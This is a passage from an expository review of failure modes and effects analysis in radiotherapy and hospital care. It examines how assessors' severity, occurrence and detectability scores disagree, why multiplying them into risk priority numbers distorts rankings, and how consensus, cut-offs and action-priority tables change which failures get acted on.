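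For example, the patient may move or the bladder may fill after the scan that positions the patient. The physicists thought staff would probably miss this and gave detectability scores of 8 to 10, averaging 9.3. The average for all six assessors was 6, so the therapists must have averaged about 2.7, and at least one of them gave a 1. The therapists operate the imaging during treatment and may know that they would see the change, or they may overrate their own vigilance. The centre had treated only 15 patients with the system, so neither group had much experience with it.

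The gap between professions is sometimes narrower. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* covers a treatment in which patients hold their breath while cameras track the body's surface. Physicists and therapists gave significantly different RPNs to 12% of the failures, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. The differences were relatively small for the one step that only physicists carry out, and larger for steps that therapists perform alone or share.

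Much of the disagreement between Detroit and Boston over a corrupted spreadsheet comes from which existing checks they counted. Both hospitals use a spreadsheet to calculate the treatment time. Boston ranked corruption of the spreadsheet first, with an RPN of 74.9. Detroit gave it 48.0, which puts it 14th in the published ranking, although the paper's text has it 15th. Detroit's staff scored the failure as more frequent than Boston's did (3.0 against 1.8) and more severe (8.0 against 7.0), but they gave it a detectability score of only 2.0, while Boston's staff gave it 5.8.

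Staff in Detroit check the manual calculation a second time and measure the dose on every patient, so they would probably notice a wrong treatment time. Under TG-100, assessors should ignore specific quality checks but not checks that form part of routine care later in the process, and a measurement made on every patient fits both descriptions. With Boston's detectability score, Detroit's RPN would have been 139 (3.0 × 8.0 × 5.8), and the spreadsheet would have ranked first there too.

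Assessors can also read the severity scale in different ways. One of the 87 failures was the radioactive source jamming in the open position while the emergency shutter failed. Its average severity score was 8.0 in Detroit and 8.3 in Boston. Based on the hospitals' emergency drills, Ahmed and colleagues expect that staff would notice quickly and that the most likely result is a minor error in dose, which scores 4 on the TG-100 scale. The higher scores follow the rule that severity means the harm if nobody catches the failure. An assessor who assumes that staff would step in, as they normally would, will score the failure about four points lower.

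Assessors can also interpret the name of a failure mode differently. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a clinic that based its scores on recorded errors. For "wrong or inaccurate dosimetrist contours", meaning mistakes in the outlines that staff draw around organs and tumours, the clinic scored both occurrence and detectability at 10, while a national task group had scored them at 6 and 5. The clinic counted every slip, including a missing slice far from the radiation beam, so its typical severity was between 1 and 3, compared with the task group's 6.2. The RPNs were nearly equal, at about 200 for the clinic and 186 for the task group, although the two sets of scores described different events.

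Comparing scores across publications is risky. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* collects several hundred high-risk failure modes with their published scores, but warns against using the scores for any analysis because the original teams used different scales, definitions and scoring methods.

Finally, assessors leave some scores blank. All the assessors in Boston gave complete scores for 66 of the 87 failures, and all those in Detroit did so for 51. Only 46 failures had complete scores from everyone at both hospitals. Oncologists tended to skip failures in quality assurance, and some therapists skipped those and some failures in patient setup. Leaving a score blank is more honest than guessing, but it means that the averages for different failures come from different people. In Detroit, the wrong treatment time ranked fifth with an RPN of 63. The published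 figures are consistent with five sets of scores, including two from therapists. Without those two, the RPN would have been 104 and the failure would have ranked second.

### Disagreement within one hospital and within one profession

Assessors who work in the same hospital still disagree. In *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for Gamma Knife radiosurgery* (Xu, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2017), eight physicists, oncologists and neurosurgeons at the University of Pittsburgh scored 86 failures in a treatment that focuses radiation on a target in the brain. All eight routinely took part in such treatments, and the team discussed the method, the list of failures and the scoring guidelines in detail beforehand.

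Xu and colleagues reported the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for each score. It averaged 0.57 for occurrence, 0.52 for severity and 0.66 for detectability. They concluded that the assessors agreed most on severity and least on detectability, which was a new idea to the assessors. They also attributed the disagreement to different interpretations of the guidelines and the failures, and to the professions' different outlooks.

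That conclusion depends on dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Severity scores averaged about 4.7 and detectability scores about 2.6, so the typical standard deviation was somewhat over two points for severity and under two for detectability. In points, the assessors disagreed more about severity. The relative figure better indicates how far disagreement will move an RPN, because the RPN is the product of the three scores. But for a rule that selects every failure with a severity of 8 or more, the spread in points matters more.

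Other studies mostly support the view that detectability is the hardest score to agree on. Ahmed and colleagues found that it divided the professions most, and Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, found the same among physicists from nine Ontario centres. In *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine*, however, agreement on the highest-risk processes was best for detectability, with a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.53 for severity and 0.14 for occurrence. *Multi‐phase failure modes and effects analysis*, which concerns low-dose lung irradiation for patients with COVID-19, states that detection was the least consistent score in every profession, but its own table contradicts this for the nine physicists, whose agreement index was 0.69 for severity,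 0.72 for detection and 0.81 for occurrence. The other professions had only two assessors each.

Assessors in the same profession also disagree. For *An FMEA evaluation of intensity modulated radiation therapy dose delivery failures*, Faught, Balter and colleagues (2017) sent an online survey to about 2,000 physicists around the world and received 181 individual and three group replies. The survey described 11 ways in which a radiotherapy machine could be slightly out of adjustment, at or near the limits that professional guidelines allow. Respondents estimated the worst dose error each could cause in a patient with head and neck cancer, then scored O, S and D.

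Each of the 11 failures received occurrence scores from 1 to 10, detectability scores from at least 1 to 9 and severity scores from at least 1 to 7. Each also came first in at least one physicist's ranking and last in another's. With 184 replies, a single unusual answer at each end is enough to produce this apparently complete disagreement. A full range becomes more likely as a survey grows, and it doesn't show how far apart two typical physicists would be.

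In their survey, Faught and colleagues found no consistent link between the scores and the background information they collected. The respondents had between 2.5 and 45 years of experience, and 92% of the individuals held a national certification. Only about half were at least somewhat familiar with FMEA, and 17% were not familiar with it, so some of the spread may come from people using the scales for the first time. Some may also be legitimate, since the respondents worked with different machines and planning systems.

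Scores probably also differ because assessors don't know how large the physical effect of an error is. *SU-E-T-192* (2014), a conference abstract on such a survey, reports physicists' estimates for a 2 mm error in the position of the metal leaves that shape the beam. They expected a dose error of 7.6% on average, with answers ranging from 0% to 50%. The measured error was 2%. Where such a measurement is possible, assessors can base the severity score on it rather than on opinion.

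### Scoring the same process years later

Ahmed and colleagues also had the Detroit physicists score the 87 failures again about two years later. Sixteen of the original top 20 were still in the top 20, a Jaccard index of 0.67, compared with at most 0.48 in the 13 comparisons between groups. The disagreements between groups are therefore probably not just random noise, since these physicists largely kept their view of which failures were most dangerous. However, this is only one group, and the result may again be based on a single set of scores.

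The RPNs themselves were less stable. Individual changes ranged from a rise of 55 to a fall of 276, with an average fall of 33. Ahmed and colleagues point out that 62 of the 87 RPNs stayed within 50 points of the earlier value. But the physicists' average RPN had been 81.6, so 50 points is a wide margin, and a fall of 33 is about 40% of that average.

Ahmed and colleagues are confident that after two years the physicists no longer remembered their scores. They attribute the fall in RPN to growing comfort with the machine. Failures that had not yet happened seemed less likely, and more experienced staff expected to catch them. The physicists may have been right, since people get better at operating a new machine, but they may also have become complacent, which would lower the RPN in the same way.

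New safety measures cannot account for most of the fall in RPNs. Detroit's published list of responses to its top 20 failures includes new measures for five of them, such as assigning one therapist solely to watch for patient movement. An average fall of 33 across 87 failures adds up to about 2,870 points. No RPN fell by more than 276, so those five failures could have contributed at most 1,380. The rest, more than half, must have come from failures for which the list shows no new measure. If the physicists had followed the instruction to ignore specific quality checks, some of the new measures should not have changed their scores.

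The list of failures also changes over longer periods. *Critical Re-Evaluation of a Failure Mode Effect Analysis* (2021) describes a radiotherapy department in Milan that analysed its process in 2009 and again about ten years later. The number of failure modes rose from 27 to 67. The department used short scales, with a highest possible RPN of 80. Treating the wrong patient was the top risk in 2009, with an RPN of 48.0. By 2020 the department had installed a barcode check in the treatment room, and this failure ranked 51st, with an RPN of 6.9. The new top risks were patients giving an incomplete medical history and doctors misreading tumour and normal tissue on a scan.

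There is good reason to believe that the risk fell, because the barcode check acts directly on the error. The size of the fall is less certain, partly because the two teams differed. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italian rad oncologists go proactive to reduce adverse events* reports that the original group included clerical staff, whom the later account does not mention, while a clinical risk engineer led the second team. The change in rank also exaggerates the fall. The first list had only 27 entries, so no failure on it could rank 51st, and the 40 extra entries on the second list could lower a failure's rank even if its score stayed the same.

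The risks now ranked highest are not necessarily new either. Patients gave incomplete histories in 2009 too, and the list may be longer only because the second team searched more thoroughly or divided the process into smaller steps.

A process can also become riskier between two analyses, even if the risk priority numbers (RPNs) of individual failures fall. *Clinical effects of re-evaluating a lung SBRT failure mode and effects analysis* (2024) concerns a form of radiotherapy that delivers a few large, precisely aimed doses to lung tumours. The team identified 232 failure modes and introduced stricter rules for approving plans, a review by colleagues before planning, and a checklist before treatment. It reports that these measures substantially reduced the RPNs. When it reassessed the process after three years, the department was treating more patients with more complex plans, and human error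 and poor communication had become more prominent causes of failure.

In each of these cases, the RPN could have fallen because the process improved or because the assessors changed how they score, and the RPN alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose a detectability score drops from 6 to 3 after a hospital adds a second check. The check may catch more errors, but the people who designed it may also have given a lower score because they expected it to work. The scale itself can also lower the RPN. In the Japanese hospitals, Tanimoto and colleagues arranged for qualified staff at other hospitals to check each hospital's measurements, and the average RPN fell from 128.3 to 64.0. Their scale gives a lower detectability score whenever a qualified person does a second check, so the RPN would have fallen even if the extra checks had found nothing.

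There is also a purely statistical reason for high scores to fall. Hospitals usually act on the failures with the highest RPNs, and some of those are high partly because the assessors happened to overrate them. On a second scoring, such errors tend not to recur in the same places. If the average RPN is m, the correlation between the two scorings is r and the overall spread stays the same, then a failure that first scored x will on average score

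m + r × (x − m)

the second time. With an average of 80 and a correlation of 0.7, a failure that first scored 300 will come back at about 234, although nothing has changed. Averaging many assessors makes this effect smaller, so it probably explains little of the fall in the Japanese study, which averaged 13. It matters more when a single team singles out its top few failures and scores them again.

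A hospital could separate improvement in a process from drift in how assessors score it with little extra work. At the second scoring, the team could also rescore the old process from its original written description. If those scores have fallen too, the assessors' scoring has changed. The team could also rescore both the failures it acted on and those it left alone, and compare the two groups.

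## What multiplying the scores does to disagreement

The RPN is the product of the scores, so disagreements in the individual scores multiply too. The Detroit therapists' and physicists' individual scores for a wrong treatment time differed at most sixfold, but their RPNs differed 33-fold. Whether that factor of 33 is meaningful depends on the type of scale used for the scores.

### Ranks used as quantities

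S, O and D are usually ordinal scores, meaning that they give an order but no stated distance between ranks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, supports only comparisons of order. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, also supports differences. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", but multiplying looks plausible once numbers replace the words. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, call this conversion into numbers arbitrary and artificial, and propose a way to rank failures without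 it.

Numbering the categories in equal steps is only a convention. Suppose the insulin team keeps its severity categories in the same order but numbers the five it used 5, 7, 10, 14 and 20 instead of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each category now counts for about 40% more than the one below it. (Krisper's examples of numbering schemes include a steeper one, in which each level counts double.)

| Failure mode | S, O, D | RPN | New S | New RPN |
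|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal arrives late | 5, 9, 5 | 225 | 5 | 225 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 7, 6, 4 | 168 | 10 | 240 |
| Tenfold dose drawn up | 9, 3, 6 | 162 | 20 | 360 |
| Glucose reading in wrong chart | 6, 4, 6 | 144 | 7 | 168 |
| Wrong patient injected | 8, 3, 4 | 96 | 14 | 168 |

The late meal drops from first place to third and the tenfold dose rises from third to first, although nobody on the team has changed their mind.

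The order of two failures stays the same under every possible renumbering of the scales only if one failure scores at least as high as the other on all three scales, and higher on at least one. The five insulin failures form ten pairs, and only one pair meets this condition, with the tenfold dose ranking above the injection into the wrong patient. The order within each of the other nine pairs depends on the numbering.

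### Bowles's four objections

The best-known case against the RPN comes from an engineering paper, Bowles's *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), which calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Shebl and colleagues set out four of his objections for a healthcare audience.

Risk priority numbers (RPNs) run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values are possible, so 88% of the range is empty. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) gives the example of 17, which no three scores can produce because it is a prime number above 10. There are also no RPNs between 901 and 999. A one-point disagreement on a single score can separate an RPN of 1 from an RPN of 2 at the bottom of the scale, and 900 from 1,000 at the top. The same difference between two RPNs can therefore mean different things at different parts of the scale.

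Bowles also objects that failures with the same RPN can be very different. Twenty-four combinations of S, O and D give an RPN of 120. On the TG-100 scales, one is a catastrophe that happens in 0.02% of cases (S 10, O 2, D 6), and another is an inconvenience that happens in more than 5% (S 2, O 10, D 6). If two assessors scored the same failure in these two ways, their RPNs would agree perfectly. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues advise against relying on differences in RPN alone when comparing groups.

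The effect of a one-point change also varies. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detectability give an RPN of 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to severity raises the first RPN by 64, to 256, but the second by only 24, to 216. The increase equals the product of the other two scores, so a disagreement about severity changes the RPN most when the failure is rated common and hard to detect.

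The last objection is that the three scales don't specify how much severity is equivalent to how much occurrence or detectability, and a hospital cannot compare two RPNs without knowing this. The insulin ward gives 7,300 injections a year. If its scores match the TG-100 anchors, an O of 9 and a D of 5 for the late meal imply about seven late meals a year that nobody notices in time. For the tenfold dose, an O of 3 and a D of 6 imply one undetected error in about five and a half years. The first event is 40 times as frequent as the second, so the ward has to decide whether 40 unnoticed late meals are worse than one unnoticed tenfold dose. The RPN ranks the late meal first even though nobody has considered that question.

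### How small disagreements grow

Suppose an assessor gives a failure an S of 8, an O of 4 and a D of 5, for an RPN of 160. A colleague who scores one point lower on each scale gets 7 × 3 × 4 = 84, and another who scores one point higher on each gets 9 × 5 × 6 = 270. The two colleagues are two points apart on each scale, but one RPN is more than three times the other. Some hospitals act on RPNs above 125, a threshold that four studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used. Such a hospital would act on this failure if it used the higher colleague's scores, but not if it used the lower colleague's.

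These are the extreme cases. Errors in different directions partly cancel, and if they are small and independent, the squares of the relative errors add up approximately:

(σ_RPN / RPN)² ≈ (σ_S / S)² + (σ_O / O)² + (σ_D / D)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of each score. If σ is one point on every scale, the relative errors in the example are 12.5% for severity, 25% for occurrence and 20% for detectability. The relative error of the RPN is then about 34%, or 55 points, which is more than the 35 points between the RPN and the threshold of 125.

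Ahmed and colleagues used this rule to calculate the spread of their RPNs. Detroit's top-ranked failure, a patient moving after being positioned, had an average RPN of 104.9 and a standard deviation of 72. Severity contributed little, with a relative spread of 10%, compared with 46% for occurrence and 50% for detectability. For some failures in the study, the standard deviation of the RPN was about double the average. The rule is an approximation, and it is inaccurate when errors are that large. For independent relative errors a, b and c, the exact square of the RPN's relative error is (1 + a²)(1 + b²)(1 + c²) − 1. If all three errors are 100%, the rule gives a relative error of 173% for the RPN, while the exact formula gives 265%.

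The assumption that the errors are independent is more serious, because a pessimistic assessor may score high on all three scales, and the errors then reinforce each other. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors raises the relative error of the RPN from 34% to 47%, and a perfect correlation raises it to 58%.

Assessors are especially likely to misjudge occurrence (O) and detectability (D) together. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, a white paper for proton therapy centres, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) note that assessors find it hard to separate the two because they may disagree about when an error counts as detected in time. An assessor who remembers only the errors that reached a patient will give a low O because staff catch most errors, and a low D for the same reason.

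Mahmoudvand, Maccioni and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distribution of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, object that the usual calculation treats severity, occurrence and detectability as independent. Their Bayesian model estimates how the three scores vary together and gives a probability distribution for the RPN instead of a single value. It performed well in simulations, and they also applied it to data such as fire risk at a gas refinery. A hospital team would still need enough independently assigned scores to estimate how they vary together, and the RPN would still be a product of ranks.

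### How the scales compress large disagreements

Multiplication makes disagreements look larger than they do in the individual scores. Compared with the frequencies that those scores stand for, however, the gap between two RPNs can be far too small. Ahmed and colleagues translated the Detroit scores for the wrong treatment time into percentages:

| | Therapists | Physicists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
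| Occurrence score | 1.5 | 7 | 4.7 |
| How often the error happens | 0.01–0.02% | 0.5–1% | about 50 |
| Detectability score | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of errors that go undetected | 0.01% | 5% | 500 |
| O × D | 1.5 | 42 | 28 |
| Undetected errors, from the percentages | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 2,700 | about 25,000 |

The percentages match the TG-100 anchors, and the one for the therapists' O of 1.5 falls between the anchors for 1 and 2. The two groups therefore disagreed by a factor of about 25,000 on how often a wrong treatment time goes undetected, but their O × D scores differ by a factor of only 28.

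The same compression affects the whole scale. From 1 to 10, the occurrence anchors rise at least 500-fold and the detectability anchors at least 2,000-fold. Their combined range is at least a million to one, which O × D compresses to a hundred to one. Emert and colleagues call the two scales "strongly non-linear" but keep the usual multiplication for continuity. On a truly logarithmic scale, each extra point would multiply the probability by a fixed factor. Multiplying the probabilities would then correspond to adding the scores, and the product of the scores would have no clear meaning.

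Multiplying the scores can rank two failures in the wrong order. Suppose both have a severity score of 6. The first has an occurrence score of 5 and a detection score of 5, so it happens in less than 0.2% of cases and staff miss 2% of the errors. The second has an occurrence score of 10 and a detection score of 2, so it happens in more than 5% of cases and staff miss 0.2%. The first failure happens and goes undetected in fewer than one case in 25,000, and the second in more than one in 10,000. But their risk priority numbers (RPNs) are 150 and 120, so a hospital with a threshold of 125 would act on the first and ignore the second, even though the second is at least two and a half times as likely to happen and go undetected.

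Krisper calls this risk inversion and gives an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox that uses a simple matrix of categories. Under a United States military standard, a fuel leak of one ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, gets a medium rating, while a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one.

Compression does have an advantage. Few clinicians know how often an error occurs to within a factor of two, and being wrong by that much usually moves the TG-100 occurrence score (O) by only about one point. But near a boundary between scores, a much smaller difference can also move it by a point. An error rate of 0.19% gets an O of 5, and 0.21% gets a 6. With a severity of 8 and a detectability of 3, the RPNs are 120 and 144, again on either side of 125.

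### Whether a rough sorting rule is enough

Defenders of the RPN do not usually claim that it measures risk. The *TG100 Implementation Guide*, a training document from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, tells readers not to get "hung up on the perfect score", because none exists. It also says that teams often sort failures by severity as well as RPN, and that two groups may produce different analyses because every department is different. This is a reasonable explanation for differences between departments, but it does not explain why therapists and physicists in the same department disagreed 25,000-fold about the same task.

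Emert and colleagues offer a more careful defence. They treat the RPN as a proxy that rises and falls with the underlying risk, and use it only to compare interventions within one process, scored on one set of scales. They reject fixed thresholds as a general rule and draw conclusions from patterns across many failures rather than from the rank of any single failure. In their analysis of 44 failures in proton therapy, checking treatments against the machine's log files lowered the total RPN by 40.3%, checking them with measurements by 34.7%, and an independent dose calculation by 8.5%. The large gap between the last two figures would probably remain if the scales were numbered differently, but the small gap between the first two might not. Emert and colleagues also warn against using the results to pick a single best method.

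Their defence has a weak point, because they use the TG-100 scales. On these scales, the RPN does not always rise with risk, as the failures with RPNs of 150 and 120 show. The percentages attached to O and D carry more information than order alone, and a team could legitimately multiply them. Multiplying the scores instead loses that extra information. Even if the team used the percentages, severity would remain a set of ranks.

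The RPN still has some value as a rough sorting rule. If the insulin team added its three scores instead of multiplying them, only the tenfold dose and the wrong prescription would swap places in the ranking of the five failures. Failures far from a threshold also tend to stay on the same side of it when scores vary. A failure with an S of 8, an O of 7 and a D of 7 has an RPN of 392, and lowering every score by one point still leaves 252. A failure with scores of 5, 3 and 3 has an RPN of 45, and raising every score by one point gives only 96. A threshold of 125 separates these two failures reliably, as long as assessors are not off by much more than a point.

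The sorting is much less reliable close to the threshold. Suppose each score for the earlier failure, rated 8, 4 and 5, is equally likely to be one point too low, correct or one point too high. Of the 27 possible combinations, 21 give an RPN above the threshold of 125 and six give one below. Two assessors making such errors independently would disagree about whether the failure exceeds the threshold 35% of the time.

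Choosing a fixed number of failures from the top of the list has the same problem. Boston acted on its top 20, and those ranked 14th to 20th had average RPNs between 45.5 and 41.5. The standard deviations of these RPNs ranged from about 25 to 35 points. With six assessors, the standard error of each average is about 10 to 14 points, several times the four-point gap between 14th and 20th place. Even the top-ranked failure, with an RPN of 74.9, is only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference above the 20th if the errors are independent. The difference may be somewhat more certain than this, because the same people scored both failures and any general tendency to score high would partly cancel.

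The *Systematic review* notes that in many studies, ranking is mainly a qualitative comparison, yet 26 of the 62 studies it covers used an RPN threshold to decide which failures were high-risk. A team that keeps a threshold could at least report how uncertain each decision is. For the failure with an RPN of 160, it could report a 78% chance that the RPN exceeds 125 under the one-point errors assumed above, and discuss the failure further before deciding whether to act on it.

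## Averaging, consensus and cut-offs: how the rule changes the list

A team has to combine its members' opinions into one score for each failure mode and then decide which scores are high enough to act on. Changing the rule for either step can change the list even if every member's opinion stays the same.

### Averaging and consensus

Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared averaging independent scores with scoring by consensus. A single team applying HFMEA to the way nurses give chemotherapy scored 30 failure modes both ways. The two methods gave different scores for almost three-fifths of them, and the difference was substantial for just over a third. Consensus put almost twice as many failures over the HFMEA cut-off as averaging did.

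Ashley, Dexter and colleagues (2011), in *Improving the Safety of Chemotherapy Administration*, give more detail about the analysis, which took place on a cancer unit in West Yorkshire. The team had eight members, but only the nurses who give the drugs scored the failures, and each wrote down a score before the discussion. By consensus, 17 of the 30 failures had a hazard score of 8 or more, so averaging must have selected about nine.

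Averaging may explain much of the gap. Nine of the 17 failures scored exactly 8, which on HFMEA's four-point scales means a 4 on one scale and a 2 on the other. Since 4 is the maximum, a single 3 among four nurses would lower the average to 3.75 and the hazard score to 7.5, just under the cut-off, unless a nurse had scored above 2 on the other scale. The discussion may also have persuaded some nurses to raise their scores.

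Ashley and Armitage favour consensus because it exposes disagreements, so the team can discuss the reasons and settle them. Their argument is strongest when assessors know different things. The Detroit therapists and physicists gave a wrong treatment time RPNs of 12.75 and 420, respectively. The average, about 216, matches neither group's rating, whereas a discussion might have established how a therapist would notice the error. Ashley and colleagues were surprised that members of the chemotherapy team, who worked together every day, had very different beliefs about the process. They report that discussing these differences improved the way the team worked together.

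Consensus can also let a confident or senior member sway the rest, and Shebl saw four pharmacists dominate one of the London teams. If everyone defers to one person, the agreed score is only as reliable as that person's, without the extra reliability of averaging independent scores.

Shebl lists published advice for teams that cannot agree on a score: they can vote and use the average as a starting point, invite an outside expert, let their most knowledgeable member decide, or adopt the higher score to be safe. These methods will often give different scores. If four members score a failure's severity at 4, 5, 5 and 9, a team that settles near the average will record a 6 and a team that adopts the highest score will record a 9, though both would describe the result as consensus.

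The hospital team in *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide "One Bed" model* used a compromise, the Delphi method. Twelve members scored each failure independently, the project leader told them the average and the spread, and they adjusted their scores in a second round. This limits the influence of loud colleagues and leaves a record of both rounds. But if people see only numbers, they may drift towards the average without learning why others disagreed.

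Many published analyses don't specify how the team reached its scores. Shebl's literature review includes 15 healthcare FMEAs with 10-point scales. Three report consensus, four report averages, one reports medians, and seven give no method.

### The disagreement that a final score hides

If a hospital keeps only the final score, nobody can later tell whether the assessors agreed. A recent example is *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* by Bry, Tran and colleagues (2026), whose department uses cameras to track the surface of a patient's body during radiotherapy. Two physicists independently scored 38 failure modes, and the team of five then discussed the differences until they agreed. Nine failure modes reached the cut-off RPN of 100. The paper did not analyse the differences between the physicists' scores as a measure of inter-rater variability.

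However, their table of the nine failures includes the gap between the two physicists' RPNs, which ranges from 0 to 66. Together with the average scores, these gaps are enough to work out some of the original RPNs. One failure was choosing the wrong template, which sets how far a patient may move before the system reacts. Its published RPN is 127.5 and the gap is 66, so if both physicists scored in whole numbers, their RPNs must have been 162 and 96. By the same reasoning, their RPNs for importing the wrong image of the patient's surface, which has a published RPN of 100, must have been 135 and 70. If the lower-scoring physicist had worked alone, neither failure would have made the list.

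One physicist also gave the higher RPN for seven of the eight failures on which the two differed. This looks more like a general habit of scoring high than separate disagreements about the facts, and assessors who discuss one failure at a time could easily miss it.

Papers that report "consensus" scores do not always mean that the team agreed on a number. Bry and colleagues call their scores consensus scores but label the published ones as averages, and several end in a half. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, report that nine staff at a hospital in Hangzhou scored separately and then agreed on S, O and D for each failure. Yet two of their RPNs are 146 and 158, and neither is the product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10, so at least some of the scores must have been fractions, as averages usually are.

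A team can avoid this problem cheaply by keeping the independent scores alongside the agreed one, with a note of why they differ.

### Where to draw the line

Once a team has its scores, it still has to choose a cut-off. Shebl found that published healthcare FMEAs used fixed RPN limits, took anything from the top two failures to the top 30, or acted on every RPN above the average. On the insulin ward, the same five sets of scores lead to four different lists:

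| Rule | Failures selected |
|---|---|
| Two highest RPNs | Late meal, wrong dose prescribed |
| RPN above the average (159) | Late meal, wrong dose prescribed, tenfold dose |
| RPN above 125 | Late meal, wrong dose prescribed, tenfold dose, reading in wrong chart |
| TG-100: top 20–25% of RPNs, plus any severity of 8 or more | Late meal, tenfold dose, wrong patient injected |

Only the late meal appears on every list. The injection into the wrong patient appears on just one.

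The review of children's hospitals by Färlin-Helin and colleagues shows how far real cut-offs vary:

| Process | Highest possible RPN | Cut-off: above | Failures listed | Failures above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart infusion pumps | 1,000 | 63 | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Use of the blood thinner heparin | 1,000 | 500 | 233 | 45 (19%) |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 100 | 18 | 67 | 13 (19%) |
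| Medicines in the operating room | 125 | 30 | 69 | 15 (22%) |
| Prescribing and giving drugs | 125 | 48 | 702 | 37 (5%) |
| Emergency department care | 125 | 75 | 106 | 58 (55%) |

A higher cut-off does not necessarily select a smaller share of failures. The infusion pump team set its limit at 6% of the highest possible RPN and the emergency department team at 60%, but both selected 55% of their failures. The emergency department may have been more dangerous, or its staff may have given similar failures higher scores. Either way, the number of "high-risk" failures is not a fair way to compare safety at two hospitals.

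Teams often choose a cut-off to suit the time they have. Bry and colleagues set theirs at 100 to keep the number of failures manageable, which is sensible but unrelated to how much risk is acceptable. Some cut-offs are very generous. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis* set its cut-off to include the top 70% of failures by criticality score.

Whether a cut-off includes the boundary value can change which failures make the list. DeRosier and colleagues set the HFMEA cut-off at 8 or more, but Färlin-Helin and colleagues list it as above 8 for two studies. On the chemotherapy unit, using above 8 instead of 8 or more would have cut the list from 17 failures to eight. In the study by Bry and colleagues, the wrong surface image had an RPN of exactly 100, so its inclusion also depends on whether the cut-off is 100 or more or above 100.

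In HFMEA, a team also applies its judgement after the cut-off. The chemotherapy team dropped six of its 17 failures, including a badly dressed cannula site, which had the maximum hazard score of 16. It added the failure of giving chemotherapy to a patient who is not fit for it, which had scored only 4. It stopped using the decision tree's question about criticality because members found it too hard to judge whether one failure could make the whole system fail. Another team could follow the same published method and make different choices at each of these points.

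McElroy, Khorzad and colleagues (2016), in *Failure mode and effects analysis*, tested whether a hospital could skip most of the scoring by rating each failure as high, medium or low risk. They compared this simpler method with the traditional scores for patient handovers from the operating room to intensive care. The simpler method gave a high rating to 22 of the 24 failures with an RPN of 300 or more (92%), but to only six of the 12 failures with the highest criticality index (usually severity multiplied by occurrence).

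These figures also show that the two traditional rules disagreed with each other. The simple method rated 22 failures as high, all with an RPN of at least 300, and only two other failures had an RPN that high. Six of the top 12 failures by criticality were not rated high, so at least four of them had an RPN below 300. McElroy and colleagues conclude that the simple method can help hospitals with little FMEA expertise, although it ranks failures less finely. The 92% figure supports their conclusion only if an RPN of 300 is the right standard, and the 50% figure for criticality gives reason to doubt that any single standard is right.

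### A look-up table in place of the RPN

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with action priority (AP), partly because of weaknesses such as very different failures getting the same number. A team still scores S, O and D from 1 to 10, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. The table gives a priority of high, medium or low, which means the team must, should or could act.

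Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, explain that severity counts most in the table, then occurrence, then detectability. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, 318 are rated high priority, 214 medium and 468 low. The table groups neighbouring scores into bands, so changing a severity score from 7 to 8, for example, never changes the priority. On the insulin ward, the late meal and the wrong prescription are rated high, the tenfold dose medium, and the other two failures low. A low-severity failure can therefore outrank a tenfold overdose if it happens often enough, and the injection into the wrong patient again drops off the list.

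The priorities also depend on the scales. The car industry wrote the table for its own scales, and its handbook advises users to review the table before using it with other scales. Kornek and Bert point out that an event that happens more than once a day has an occurrence score of 7 in the handbook but 9 or 10 in the joint recommendations of four German radiation protection and radiotherapy bodies. A hospital that scores on one scale and looks up the result in a table written for another may get the wrong priority.

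Kornek and Bert also simulated how much work each method creates. They drew 10,000 sets of scores that resembled those in the TG-100 report, and improved O or D at random until each failure became acceptable. AP required 1.7 actions per failure, and the RPN required 3.6. Fewer actions save staff time, but the difference follows from where each method sets its limits. The simulation cannot show whether the extra actions would have prevented harm.

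The two methods can rank failures in opposite orders when applied to the same scores. In Hangzhou, Wu and colleagues gave a poor link between two computer systems an RPN of 146 and a medium priority. Clinicians' lack of awareness of testing protocols had a lower RPN, 126, but a high priority. Similarly, a failure with an RPN of 75 was rated medium priority, while one with an RPN of 96 was rated low.

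### Nine physicists in Ontario

Rangel and colleagues compared AP with the RPN on a larger scale. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario listed failures in a typical radiotherapy workflow. To find out how much protection hospitals gain from testing each patient's treatment plan before use, they scored detectability as if that test were missing but every other routine check were in place.

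The project ran for about three years. The physicists first scored 46 failures individually, then met to discuss them and cut the list to 37. They rewrote vague entries as concrete scenarios, and their scores moved closer together. After reading other published analyses, they expanded the list to 63. They discussed any failure whose scores had a standard deviation above 3, and each physicist could then revise their score. After discussion, they still disagreed more about detectability than about severity or occurrence.

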